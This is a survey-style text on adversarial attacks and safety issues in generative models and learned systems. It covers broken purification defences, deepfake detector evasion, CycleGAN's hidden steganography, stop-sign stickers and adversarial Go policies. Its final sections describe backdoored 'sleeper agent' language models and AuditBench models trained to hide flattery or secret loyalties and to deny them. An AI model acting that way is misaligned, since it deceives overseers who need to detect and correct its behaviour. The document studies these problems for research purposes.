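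Samangouei and colleagues presented the search in step 1 as extra protection, since an attacker who wants the gradient has to work back through all 200 of its steps. This should have been a warning that the defence might only be hiding the gradient. So should their results under FGSM with the same budget, where one classifier scored 98.8% against a white-box attacker, who knew everything, and at most 93.1% against an attacker who had to attack a substitute. More knowledge can't make an attacker weaker, so the white-box attack must have been failing for some reason other than real robustness.

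Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Adaptive attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly.

They attacked Defense-GAN in two ways. First, they looked for adversarial examples among the images the generator itself can make. In the two-pixel example, (0.7, 0.7) is as far from the original as (0.7, 0.5), but the generator can produce it, so Defense-GAN's search would leave it unchanged. They found adversarial examples of this kind for every digit they tried, so a version of Defense-GAN that always found the nearest image would have an accuracy of 0% against this attack. On average, the change had to be 1.46 times as large as for an unprotected classifier.

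The search in the real Defense-GAN doesn't always find the nearest image, and its errors moved these examples enough to spoil the attack. For the second attack, Athalye and colleagues ran the search as normal but computed the gradient as though the search left the image unchanged, which reduced accuracy to 55%. The remaining robustness came from the search failing to find the nearest image, as its designers had intended it to, and that is a weak basis for a defence.

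Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, had independently developed nearly the same defence and found the same weakness. In a July 2019 revision, they looked for images the generator can make that stay misclassified after small random shifts, which simulate errors in the defence's search. Defense-GAN's accuracy fell to 3% with the budget and settings Athalye and colleagues had used, and to 5% with the settings Samangouei and colleagues recommend. The budget was large, at about 2.7 times the average change needed to fool an unprotected classifier, but *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes Defense-GAN as broken, without qualification.

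Images made from scratch may also get past the defence. *Generative Models for Security* (2021) notes that they contain no explicit perturbation for it to remove.

Jalal and colleagues also turned their attack into a form of adversarial training. The attacker searches for two noise vectors whose images are close together but which the classifier labels differently, and training then changes the classifier to treat the images alike. The search is easier than PGD's because a noise vector has far fewer values than an image has pixels. Combined with ordinary adversarial training, the method raised accuracy on MNIST from the previous best of 91.88% to 96.26% under attacks that could move an image by a Euclidean distance of at most 1.5. It needs a generator that covers the real data well, which is much easier to build for digits than for photographs. If the generator is poor, the classifier is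 trained on pairs of unrealistic images that it would never be given in use.

### Purification with diffusion models

Defense-GAN is an example of adversarial purification, in which a generative model cleans an image before it goes to a classifier. PixelDefend did the same with a model that generates images one pixel at a time. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46%, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 9%. Many people blamed such failures on the generative models, since a GAN with mode collapse can't reproduce every clean image.

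Diffusion models are better at covering the data, and they already work by removing noise. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a method called DiffPure. It mixes random noise into the attacked image, x_a, to get

√α · x_a + √(1 − α) · noise

and then has the diffusion model remove the noise. (Another group developed a very similar idea at the same time.) The added noise drowns out the perturbation, and the diffusion model restores a plausible clean image. Nie and colleagues proved that as noise increases, the distributions of clean and attacked images can only move closer together, as measured by the KL divergence.

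Suppose the clean and attacked versions of an image are a distance of 1 apart. With α = 0.9, the two noisy distributions have centres three standard deviations apart, and the KL divergence between them is 4.5. With α = 0.5, the centres are one standard deviation apart and the divergence is 0.5. But more noise also removes more of the picture, and eventually the diffusion model will restore a plausible image of something else. A small amount of noise usually works best, because the perturbations are small too.

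Nie and colleagues reported accuracy under AutoAttack up to 5.44 points higher than the best adversarial training of the time on CIFAR-10, and up to 7.68 points higher on ImageNet. They reported a lead of up to 36 points against kinds of attack that the adversarially trained networks had not been trained on. To test adaptive attacks, they had to compute the gradient back through a long series of denoising steps. This normally takes too much memory, so they solved a second equation that retraces the steps.

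Other researchers soon questioned whether this was enough. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) re-examined the method and recommended how to set up both the defence and the attacks on it. *DiffAttack* (2023) gives three reasons why earlier attacks had failed on diffusion purification: the gradients vanish or explode, the computation takes too much memory, and the defence is random. All three make robustness hard to measure, and the first had made Defense-GAN look strong. The paper reports successful attacks designed to get round these problems. DiffPure's original figures are therefore best read as upper limits on its robustness, and its lead over adversarial training as unproven.

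Purification nevertheless spread quickly. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) lists versions for audio, three-dimensional data and images of cancerous tissue. Some later methods use the attacked image to guide the denoising, which lets them add more noise without losing the content. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (November 2024) said that these guided methods still lacked even basic recommendations for testing.

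Adversarially trained networks still led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list in April 2026, but the list restricts random defences like DiffPure, so the ranking doesn't settle which approach is better. Diffusion models have a clearer record as a source of training data. Nie and colleagues mention earlier work in which generated images improved adversarial training and diffusion models helped most. The network that set the 2024 CIFAR-10 record also trained on synthetic images. A generator used only to supply training data isn't part of the finished classifier, so it can't hide the classifier's gradients.

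### What CycleGAN stored in its maps

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found something very like an attack in a system that, unlike the earlier examples, was not designed to attack or defend a classifier.

CycleGAN learns to translate between two kinds of image without matched pairs. Chu and colleagues trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One generator, F, turns a photograph into a map, and another, G, turns a map into a photograph. Two discriminators check whether the outputs look like real maps and photographs. Another term in the loss, ‖G(F(x)) − x‖, penalizes any difference between a photograph and the version that has passed through both generators, and a similar term does the same for maps.

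The reconstructed photographs were almost too accurate. One original showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map made from it showed plain grey in that spot, yet the dots reappeared exactly in the reconstruction. A map doesn't record the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, so many photographs fit the same map, and G must have been getting the details from somewhere else.

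When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast of the generated map, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern in areas that looked blank. Several tests suggested that this pattern held the details. Random noise of about 3 levels out of 256, too weak to see, damaged the reconstruction nearly as much as random noise of any strength could. JPEG compression also destroyed it. Smooth noise, which varies slowly across the image, did little harm, so the reconstruction did not depend mainly on the visible map. They also edited a tree into a photograph at two places and recorded how each edit changed the map. Adding both changes to the original map produced a photograph with both trees.

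The link to adversarial examples comes from the loss. An attacker of G would look for a map y that makes ‖G(y) − x*‖ small, where x* is a photograph of the attacker's choice. Chu and colleagues did this and found that an invisible change to almost any map could make G produce the chosen photograph. The training loss has the same form, with F(x) in place of y, so training rewards F for producing maps that act as adversarial inputs to G. The same loss also updates G's weights, rewarding G for responding to F's faint signals. As training went on, the change needed to control G's output became smaller, whereas adversarial training makes a classifier less sensitive to such changes.

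The discriminator's continued learning helps explain why generators don't usually produce noise, but in this case the pattern survived it. The discriminators may have been unable to detect the pattern, or the reward for an accurate reconstruction may have outweighed the penalty. Retraining a discriminator therefore does not guarantee that a generator's output is free of hidden patterns when another part of the loss rewards them.

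Chu and colleagues suggested giving the maps an extra channel to store the missing details openly, but had not yet tried it. They also warned that any loss that passes one network's output through another, as in GANs, could have the same problem.

### Attacks on detectors and quality scores

A detector of synthetic images has the same task as a GAN's discriminator, but it usually stays fixed after release, which gives an attacker time to study it.

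In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) attacked a detector that had an AUC of 0.97 on a set of 94,036 images. This means it gave a random synthetic image a higher "fake" score than a random real one 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Compressing or blurring the images, as someone might do to hide that they are synthetic, left the AUC above 0.94. Ordinary compression and blurring don't use the detector's gradient, so Carlini and Farid tested several attacks that do, on 10,000 synthetic images. One of their attacks changed the generator's input instead of editing the pixels directly, much as Song and colleagues had done. Another made the detector call a real photograph fake, which could be just as useful to someone who wants to discredit the photograph.

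According to *Nearly Solved?* (2024), attacks of this kind, some with only query access, reduced the accuracy of the leading detectors of their time by about 70% to 99.9%. Later attacks made synthetic images statistically more like real ones, which helped them evade several detectors at once. Others made invisible changes to fake videos, and these changes still worked after ordinary video compression. The paper also calls for smaller detectors that could run on people's own devices. Such detectors would make checking web pages practical but would probably also give attackers a copy to study.

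Defensive methods can also help an attacker. A purifier removes faint patterns, both those an attacker added and those an investigator relies on, which is why *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* discusses purification in connection with hiding traces of image manipulation.

Quality scores are open to the same attacks, as the noise images with an excellent FID showed. *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* found that the Inception Score is also vulnerable. If an attacker made 1,000 noise images and the classifier confidently assigned each to a different ImageNet class, the set would get the maximum Inception Score of 1,000, far higher than real photographs get.

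## What GANs mean for safety

A GAN can cause harm in two ways. If the generator works well, people can use its output to deceive others. If it has learned the wrong distribution, its output can mislead the people who rely on it, even when nobody intends harm. For example, a hospital might train a diagnostic system on synthetic scans that are wrong.

### How well people recognise GAN faces

*AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (Nightingale and Farid, 2022) is the best-known test of whether people can tell GAN-made faces from real ones. The researchers paired each of 400 faces made by StyleGAN2 with a photograph of a real person of similar age, gender, race and appearance. In the first experiment, 315 people each saw 128 faces, half of them real, and judged whether each was real or synthetic. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *How realistic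 are AI-generated faces?* reports that their average accuracy was 48.2%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Another 219 people, who first learned which errors to look for and then got feedback after every answer, reached 59%.

In a third experiment, 223 people rated the faces for trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 7, and the synthetic faces scored 7.7% higher on average than the real ones. Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces* reports that fewer of the synthetic faces were smiling (58.8% against 65.5%), so smiles don't explain the difference. The difference is small, about a third of a point near the middle of the scale, but it favours fraudsters who use synthetic faces.

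*Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used the newer StyleGAN3 and also tested super-recognisers, people with exceptional skill at recognising faces. In one test, participants saw one face for up to ten seconds and said whether it was real. In the other, they saw a real and a synthetic face side by side and picked the synthetic one. Separate groups took each test after about five minutes of training, which pointed out errors such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth and included ten practice faces with feedback. Each group in the table had between 61 and 76 people.

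| Test | Group | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One face: share of synthetic faces spotted | Super-recognisers | 41% | 64% |
| One face: share of synthetic faces spotted | Ordinary participants | 31% | 51% |
| Two faces: share of correct choices | Super-recognisers | 54% | 64% |
| Two faces: share of correct choices | Ordinary participants | 42% | 48% |

The figures for single faces measure accuracy on the synthetic faces only, so someone who called every face real would score 0% but would be right half the time overall. According to Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces*, untrained super-recognisers also called 39% of the real faces fake, and ordinary participants about 46%. Overall accuracy was therefore about 51% for the super-recognisers and 42% for the ordinary participants.

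Ordinary participants did significantly worse than chance, so they must have noticed some real difference between the faces and interpreted it the wrong way round. Those who were trained scored at about chance, while trained super-recognisers did clearly better than chance. The trained and untrained groups were different people, but greater natural skill is unlikely to explain the trained super-recognisers' advantage, because they had scored slightly lower than the untrained super-recognisers on some of the face-recognition tests used to select them.

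Fraudsters can get past people trained to look for errors by choosing a picture without any. Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, taught people to use their overall impression of a face instead. Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) explains that synthetic faces tend to be more symmetrical, well-proportioned and attractive, and that untrained people often take these qualities as signs of a real person. All 45 participants improved on faces they hadn't trained on, and their mean accuracy nearly doubled. That is a very large effect for a small sample, but a team in Canada replicated it online. The large improvement also fits the worse-than-chance scores, since people who misread a cue can improve a great deal by reversing how they interpret it. So far the researchers have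 shown this only for StyleGAN faces.

### Which deepfakes come from GANs

Most of these experiments used faces from one family of GANs, which is now a narrow sample of synthetic media. Gray and colleagues describe synthetic faces in general as the product of GANs, but that was already out of date in 2025. It is hard to say what share of deepfakes still comes from GANs, because the people who make them rarely disclose their tools. The usual methods differ by the kind of fake:

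- **Portraits of people who don't exist.** StyleGAN is still a convenient source, since it is free to download and makes a face in one pass. Diffusion models can make such portraits too, with more control over the setting.
- **Face swaps.** The videos that gave deepfakes their name in 2017 came from autoencoders, networks that compress a face and then redraw it as somebody else's. Many later tools add a discriminator to make the result sharper, so they are partly GANs.
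- **Images and video made from a text prompt.** These come mostly from diffusion models and from models that generate an image piece by piece, as a language model generates text. Some fast versions had a discriminator during training, like the one-step video generator of Lin and colleagues.
- **Fake nude images.** DeepNude, a notorious 2019 app, used a GAN. Newer services can use diffusion models that repaint part of a photograph.
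- **Cloned voices.** The part of the system that decides what the voice should sound like is usually not a GAN, but the last stage, which turns this description into a sound wave, often is.

There is some evidence that newer tools are at least as convincing as GANs. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), who list ChatGPT among their keywords, state their finding in their title, *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*. A restriction on GANs alone would therefore miss most of the problem.

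### Labelling duties in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applies to synthetic content whatever kind of model produced it. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text as artificial in a machine-readable format. A provider is roughly the company that develops a system and puts it on the market.

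Deployers, who use a system, have their own duties. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), they must clearly label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text published on matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It gave providers of existing systems four more months to start marking their output, so that they could adapt without disrupting the market. It left the start date for new systems unchanged.

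| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Marking by providers of systems that reach the market on or after this date |
| 2 August 2026 | Labels on deepfakes and public-interest text, and notice to people who are dealing with a chatbot |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking by providers of systems that were on the market before 2 August |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban, under Article 5, on AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |

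A face generator that went on sale in July 2026 therefore has until December to start marking its images, while one that went on sale in September had to mark them from the first day. The ban in the last row also covers general-purpose systems if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material with them and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. The code asks for several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata (Cuatrecasas, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). More than one layer is sensible because metadata is easy to lose, for instance when someone takes a screenshot.

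The legal value of signing the code is less clear. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate, so signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. But according to the amending regulation, such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity. Signing is probably useful but not conclusive evidence of compliance. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller companies are treated more leniently. The Commission adopted guidelines on the scope of these duties on 20 July, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

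Marking should help with content from companies that obey the law, which is a large share of what people see. It won't help much against a fraudster using a copy of StyleGAN downloaded years ago, because that copy adds no mark.

### Groups that a generator leaves out

A generator can also do harm when its owner means well. Developers sometimes use synthetic data to enlarge a training set, or share it in place of records they can't release. If the generator has mode collapse, that data may leave out whole groups, most likely small ones.

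Suppose 2% of the patients in a set of scans have an unusual anatomy, and the generator reproduces the other scans perfectly but never produces one with that anatomy. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real data is then only about 0.007 nats, a hundredth of its maximum, so even an ideal discriminator penalizes the omission only slightly. A real discriminator also gets few examples of the anatomy. If it trains on 32 real scans at a time, slightly more than half of the batches contain none.

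FID may not reveal the loss either. If a single feature has a standard deviation of 1 within each group and its average is 2 points higher in the small group, leaving that group out gives an FID of about 0.003, compared with 0.25 for a generator with half the correct standard deviation.

A classifier trained on this data has no examples of the missing patients to learn from. If the test set is also synthetic, the classifier's accuracy will look fine. The remedy is to test on real data and to count each group in the generator's output, as researchers did with the 1,000 combinations of stacked digits. Counting works only for groups that someone has labeled.

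Face generators show a milder form of the same problem. The British Psychological Society's *AI faces seem realer than real* describes a study by Elizabeth Miller and colleagues in which people judged White synthetic faces to be human more often than real ones. Gray and colleagues found that participants tended to be better at spotting synthetic faces that weren't White. This may be because the generators learned from more White faces, though we can't tell from detection rates alone.

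### Tumours that appear or vanish

Image translation has a related fault that can occur even when training succeeds. Some developers use CycleGAN and similar systems to turn one kind of medical scan into another, for example to save the patient a second scan. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) warned in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* that the results could lead to misdiagnosis if sick or healthy people are over-represented in the target images. In their brain-scan examples, a system whose target images contained no tumours tended to remove them, and one whose target images all contained tumours tended to add them.

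Suppose half the scans a GAN is given to translate show a tumour, but only 10% of the target scans do. If the generator preserves every tumour, half of its output will show one. The best discriminator then gives a tumour scan a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17, of being real, and a healthy scan a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64. The generator can therefore improve its score by erasing tumours. To match the target distribution exactly, it would have to erase them from the scans of four out of five patients who have them.

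CycleGAN's reconstruction loss is supposed to prevent this. But the faint patterns that Chu and colleagues found in CycleGAN's maps suggest that a tumour could in principle vanish from the scan a doctor looks at and still reappear in the reconstruction.

*Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of GANs in cancer imaging, discusses the same danger. It reports that pix2pix, which trains on matched pairs of images, was more stable than CycleGAN but probably still invented some features. Both results are to be expected, because a matched pair shows whether the patient has a tumour, but the discriminator still rewards output that looks typical. The review suggests an extra loss for areas that an expert has outlined, which would penalise the generator directly for changing a known tumour but couldn't protect one that nobody has found yet. Cohen and colleagues recommended that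 doctors not interpret translated images directly, and the later review gives no reason to relax that advice.

### Whether a generator copies its training data

Synthetic data protects patients' privacy only if the generator doesn't reveal whose records it learned from. An outsider who already has someone's scan can test whether it was in the training set. If they also have the discriminator, they can check how "real" it rates the scan, because a discriminator that has memorised its training images will tend to rate them higher than other real images. With only the generator, they can search for the noise that produces the closest match to the scan. An unusually close match, compared with matches for scans known to be outside the training set, suggests that the scan was in it.

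In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested how well an attacker could tell which images GANs and diffusion models were trained on. When the test wrongly flagged only one in a thousand images from outside the training set, it correctly identified 50% of the diffusion models' training images and less than 30% of the GANs'. GANs leak less, but even a 30% chance of being identified would concern a patient in a study of a rare disease.

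The same paper also reports recovering training images themselves, a more serious leak because the attacker doesn't need to have the record in advance. The researchers extracted 95 of the 50,000 training images from E2GAN, a GAN trained on CIFAR-10.

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that a generator doesn't copy its training images directly, because it sees them only through the discriminator's gradients. *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images* (2023) similarly argues that this indirect access will limit memorisation. The extracted images show that a generator can copy, but the evidence better supports the weaker claim that it copies less. The best diffusion model in Carlini's comparison memorised twice as many images as StyleGAN-ADA, a GAN with the same FID. This doesn't prove that the indirect gradients are the reason, since the two kinds of model differ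 in many other ways, and diffusion models are trained explicitly to reconstruct their training images.

GAN theory gives no reason to expect privacy either. With 50,000 training images, the distribution the networks are trained on gives each of those images a probability of 1/50,000 and every other image zero. The ideal discriminator would reject any other image, so the ideal generator would produce only the training set. Real GANs fall short of this because their networks and training are limited. Better GANs may therefore copy more, and StyleGAN-ADA did memorise three times as many images as the weakest GANs in the comparison.

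Generators that begin as diffusion models need separate tests. For example, the 2014 argument doesn't apply to Lin and colleagues' video generator, because its weights come from a model trained directly on real data.

Recent evidence on GANs is limited. *Iterative Ensemble Training with Anti-Gradient Control for Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024) cites earlier work in which GANs occasionally reproduced faces from their training data, but notes that researchers have since turned to diffusion models. *Beware of diffusion models* compared the two on brain scans and chest X-rays and concluded that diffusion models trained on few patients are likely to memorise their images. It also found that most earlier papers on medical diffusion models didn't mention the problem. A hospital choosing between the two may face a trade-off, because a GAN is less likely to reproduce patients'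 scans but may leave out unusual cases.

### Why minimax training doesn't make a GAN robust

A GAN's discriminator is usually a poor deepfake detector, even though it is trained to reject fakes. If GAN training succeeds completely, the discriminator does no better than chance. If training stops earlier, the discriminator has learned the flaws of one generator, which other generators may not share.

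The discriminator also isn't robust to attack. Ordinary GAN training doesn't include the search for a worst-case change that adversarial training runs on every image. The only fakes the discriminator is trained on are those its generator produces, and an attacker who can compute the discriminator's gradient can try others. A gradient penalty helps a little, but it acts only at the points where the developer measures the slope and guarantees nothing elsewhere. Carlini and Farid showed that detectors built specifically for synthetic images can also fail under attack.

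A synthetic face is a list of pixel values like any other image, so an attacker can perturb it to change a classifier's answer. Generators that take an image as input can also be attacked, as Chu and colleagues showed by controlling CycleGAN's output. They didn't try this on medical scans, but training a generator for scans the same way would not prevent the attack.

Training a classifier on data from a generator does not alone make it robust. The top network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard was trained on synthetic images, but it also had adversarial training.

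## What attacks on learned systems mean for safety

A model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how it behaves on inputs chosen to make it fail. An undefended CIFAR-10 classifier labels about 95% of ordinary test images correctly, but none of them after AutoAttack has altered them. Average accuracy weights each kind of input by how often it appears in the test, whereas an attacker who finds an input that causes a failure can use it every time, however rare it is. If a model fails on one input in a million, those failures lower its accuracy by only 0.0001 percentage points, and a test on 10,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of including any of them.

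### Stickers on road signs

Most image attacks change the pixel values in a file. Someone who wants to fool a car usually can't reach the file, so they have to change what the camera sees. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, did this with black and white stickers on a stop sign.

A pattern that works in one photograph may fail when the camera moves. The researchers therefore searched for one pattern that worked on average across many photographs of the sign, taken from different distances and angles and varied further by computer. A mask confined the changes to patches shaped to look like graffiti, and an extra term in the loss penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce. The stickers are visible, but people are used to seeing vandalised signs.

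Eykholt and colleagues built two classifiers to attack. The first was 91% accurate on a test set of US road signs. It recognised a clean stop sign from all 15 camera positions, which were between 5 and 40 feet away. When they added stickers to the sign, it chose their target label, "Speed Limit 45", from every position. They then drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles an hour with a smartphone camera on the car and classified every tenth frame. The stickers produced the target label in 84.8% of these frames. Similar stickers made for the second classifier, which was 95.7% accurate, worked from 80% of the positions and in 87.5% of the frames.

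The test conditions favoured the attacker. Eykholt and colleagues had full access to both classifiers, neither of which came from a car, and they cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled it. With partly random cropping, the stickers made the first classifier give the attacker's chosen label only 70% of the time, although its label was still wrong 90% of the time. For the second classifier, the figures were 60% and 100%.

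These attacks do much worse on real cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested earlier attacks that hide a sign, including the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, on four vehicle models from best-selling US brands. They designed the patterns on public sign-recognition models, since carmakers don't publish theirs. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, public model and vehicle, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

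Part of the reason may be that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, so a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect the sign. If there are 20 such moments and the attack has an independent 95% chance of success at each, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. False signs stay in memory too, so an attack that makes the car detect a sign that isn't there has to succeed only once. Over the same 20 moments, an independent 5% chance at each gives that attack about a 64% chance of success.

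When Wang and colleagues included this memory in their calculations, some attacks with reported success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model. A classifier's failure rate can therefore be a poor guide to the failure rate of the car that uses it. But the 6.67% is an average over 30 combinations, and an attacker who knows which two always work can use only those.

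### Go programs that lose to amateurs' victims

KataGo was the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go when researchers attacked it in 2022. It learned mainly by playing against itself, which made its training adversarial in the wide sense. Idealised self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, so Go seems a good place to look for robustness.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. Their first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. When they added a rule against early passing, this attacker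 lost all 1,000 games.

A new attacker, trained against the patched version of KataGo, found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker plays Go badly, and amateurs beat it. An expert on the team studied its games, learned its strategy and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. In NIST's terms this attack is evasion, although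 the attacker plays only legal moves.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games, 0.08% at first, from positions with such rings. A network released in May 2023 won all 50 of its test games against the original attacker. After more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network when the network searched 4,096 positions.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two new ones. For the first new defence, they spent nine rounds alternately training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the second, they built a new Go program on a different type of network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's design was causing the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

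| Defended program | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Rows for the same program list different attackers. Every attacker except the first relied on some form of ring. The first got KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason, and training it took only 6% of the computing used for KataGo.

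The defences helped. The attacker that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions. Training against any fixed attack also took little compute, but attackers can change their methods. The defended programs seem to have learned to recognise only particular kinds of ring, whereas people can explain the ring trick to a beginner and easily cope with its variations.

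Because the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. In self-play, the opponent has the same weakness and so never exploits it. They suggest that training on many more attacks might work, but in their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

### Why robustness is harder to define for language models

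The position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, revised for a 2026 conference) argues that language models' robustness is harder to define, achieve and measure because they lack a clear criterion for success. In contrast, a game of Go has a winner, and a photograph usually has a correct label.

Attacks on images need a perturbation budget, a limit on how much the attacker may change the image, because the right answer depends on the image. If an attacker could replace a cat with a dog, "dog" would be the correct answer. Chatbot developers want some outputs, such as working instructions for a weapon, never to appear, whatever the prompt says. Any prompt is therefore a legitimate attack, with no obvious limit on how it may differ from an ordinary one. If the weights are public, the attacker can even retrain the model. Retraining doesn't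 count as an attack on an image classifier, because it can ruin any classifier.

A chatbot also has many acceptable answers to most questions, and "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge the answers. Some of these judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing dangerous. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can score almost perfectly and still be unsafe against prompts that the judge gets wrong. People who aren't experts also struggle to judge answers, because they can't tell whether dangerous instructions would work. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so testers have to measure usefulness as well.

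Searches for failures are also weaker for language models than for image classifiers. On images, automatic attacks that follow the gradient find worse cases than people do. Text can't change by tiny amounts, and nobody can write down the attacker's goal as an exact loss, so skilled people still find failures that automatic searches miss. Passing an automatic test is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than withstanding PGD is for an image classifier. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce.

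The boundaries of the training data are just as unclear. This complicates membership inference, because a language model may be able to summarize the plot of a novel after training on reviews and encyclopedias but not the book itself. Researchers who gather comparison texts after a model's release can also draw false conclusions, because those texts may differ from the training data in ways that have nothing to do with membership.

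Rando and colleagues consider the objection that a chatbot's task may be easier than a classifier's, since a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. They reply that the same dangerous knowledge can be expressed in many ways. To the objection that newer models are harder to attack than older ones, they reply that this may be true on average, but that worst-case security has barely improved and most models still fail under attack.

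Their title is stronger than their argument supports, because if robustness is hard to measure, a lack of progress is also hard to show. But recent measurements don't show steady improvement. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that the rate of successful attacks fell from 5.76% to 2.72% between two of Anthropic's models, then rose to 8.19% in a minor update.

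### What adversarial training does to a model's dispositions

A developer who discovers a harmful behaviour wants to remove the model's tendency to behave that way whenever the right conditions arise. Adversarial training affects this tendency only indirectly, by training the model on inputs that a search has found that trigger it. What the model learns from these inputs determines whether its behaviour also changes on others.

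Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a prompt contains a certain code word, and testers find some similar words that also trigger the behaviour. Training on prompts containing those similar words can remove the behaviour altogether, or it can teach the model to misbehave only on the exact code word. If the code word never appears in training, both outcomes have the same loss, and testing on the same kind of prompt won't show which one occurred.

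In January 2024, *Sleeper Agents*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, showed that backdoors in language models can survive standard safety training, including adversarial training. One backdoor made a model behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, and so to hide the behaviour more effectively. Hubinger and colleagues installed the backdoors on purpose, so their experiment provides little evidence about how often a model would acquire such a disposition in normal training. But it shows that good behaviour after adversarial training is weak evidence that the disposition has gone.

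Researchers have since used adversarial training to make models hide their behaviour deliberately. *AuditBench* (2026) is a set of models for testing methods of finding hidden behaviours. Each is a language model with 70 billion weights, trained to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 such behaviours, including flattery and secret political loyalties. Its developers then used adversarial training to make the models less likely to admit the behaviour, and the effect carried over to 50 prompts outside the training set.

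A better search for failures should reduce the number that training misses. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), a language model trains against a second one that learns to write attacks. The resulting model resisted several established automatic attacks much better than the comparison models did, especially attacks that use readable text. The paper calls these attacks adaptive because they adjust to the model's answers, but the researchers ran them with default settings and did not redesign them for this defence. In Go, the defences looked good until someone trained a new attacker against them.

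### Training against perturbed activations

A developer can search for changes to a model's activations that trigger a bad behaviour, rather than for a prompt that does. Activations are the lists of numbers that a language model converts text into and passes from layer to layer. Unlike words, they can change by small amounts, so the developer can again use gradients and perturbation budgets. Training a model against these internal perturbations is called latent adversarial training.

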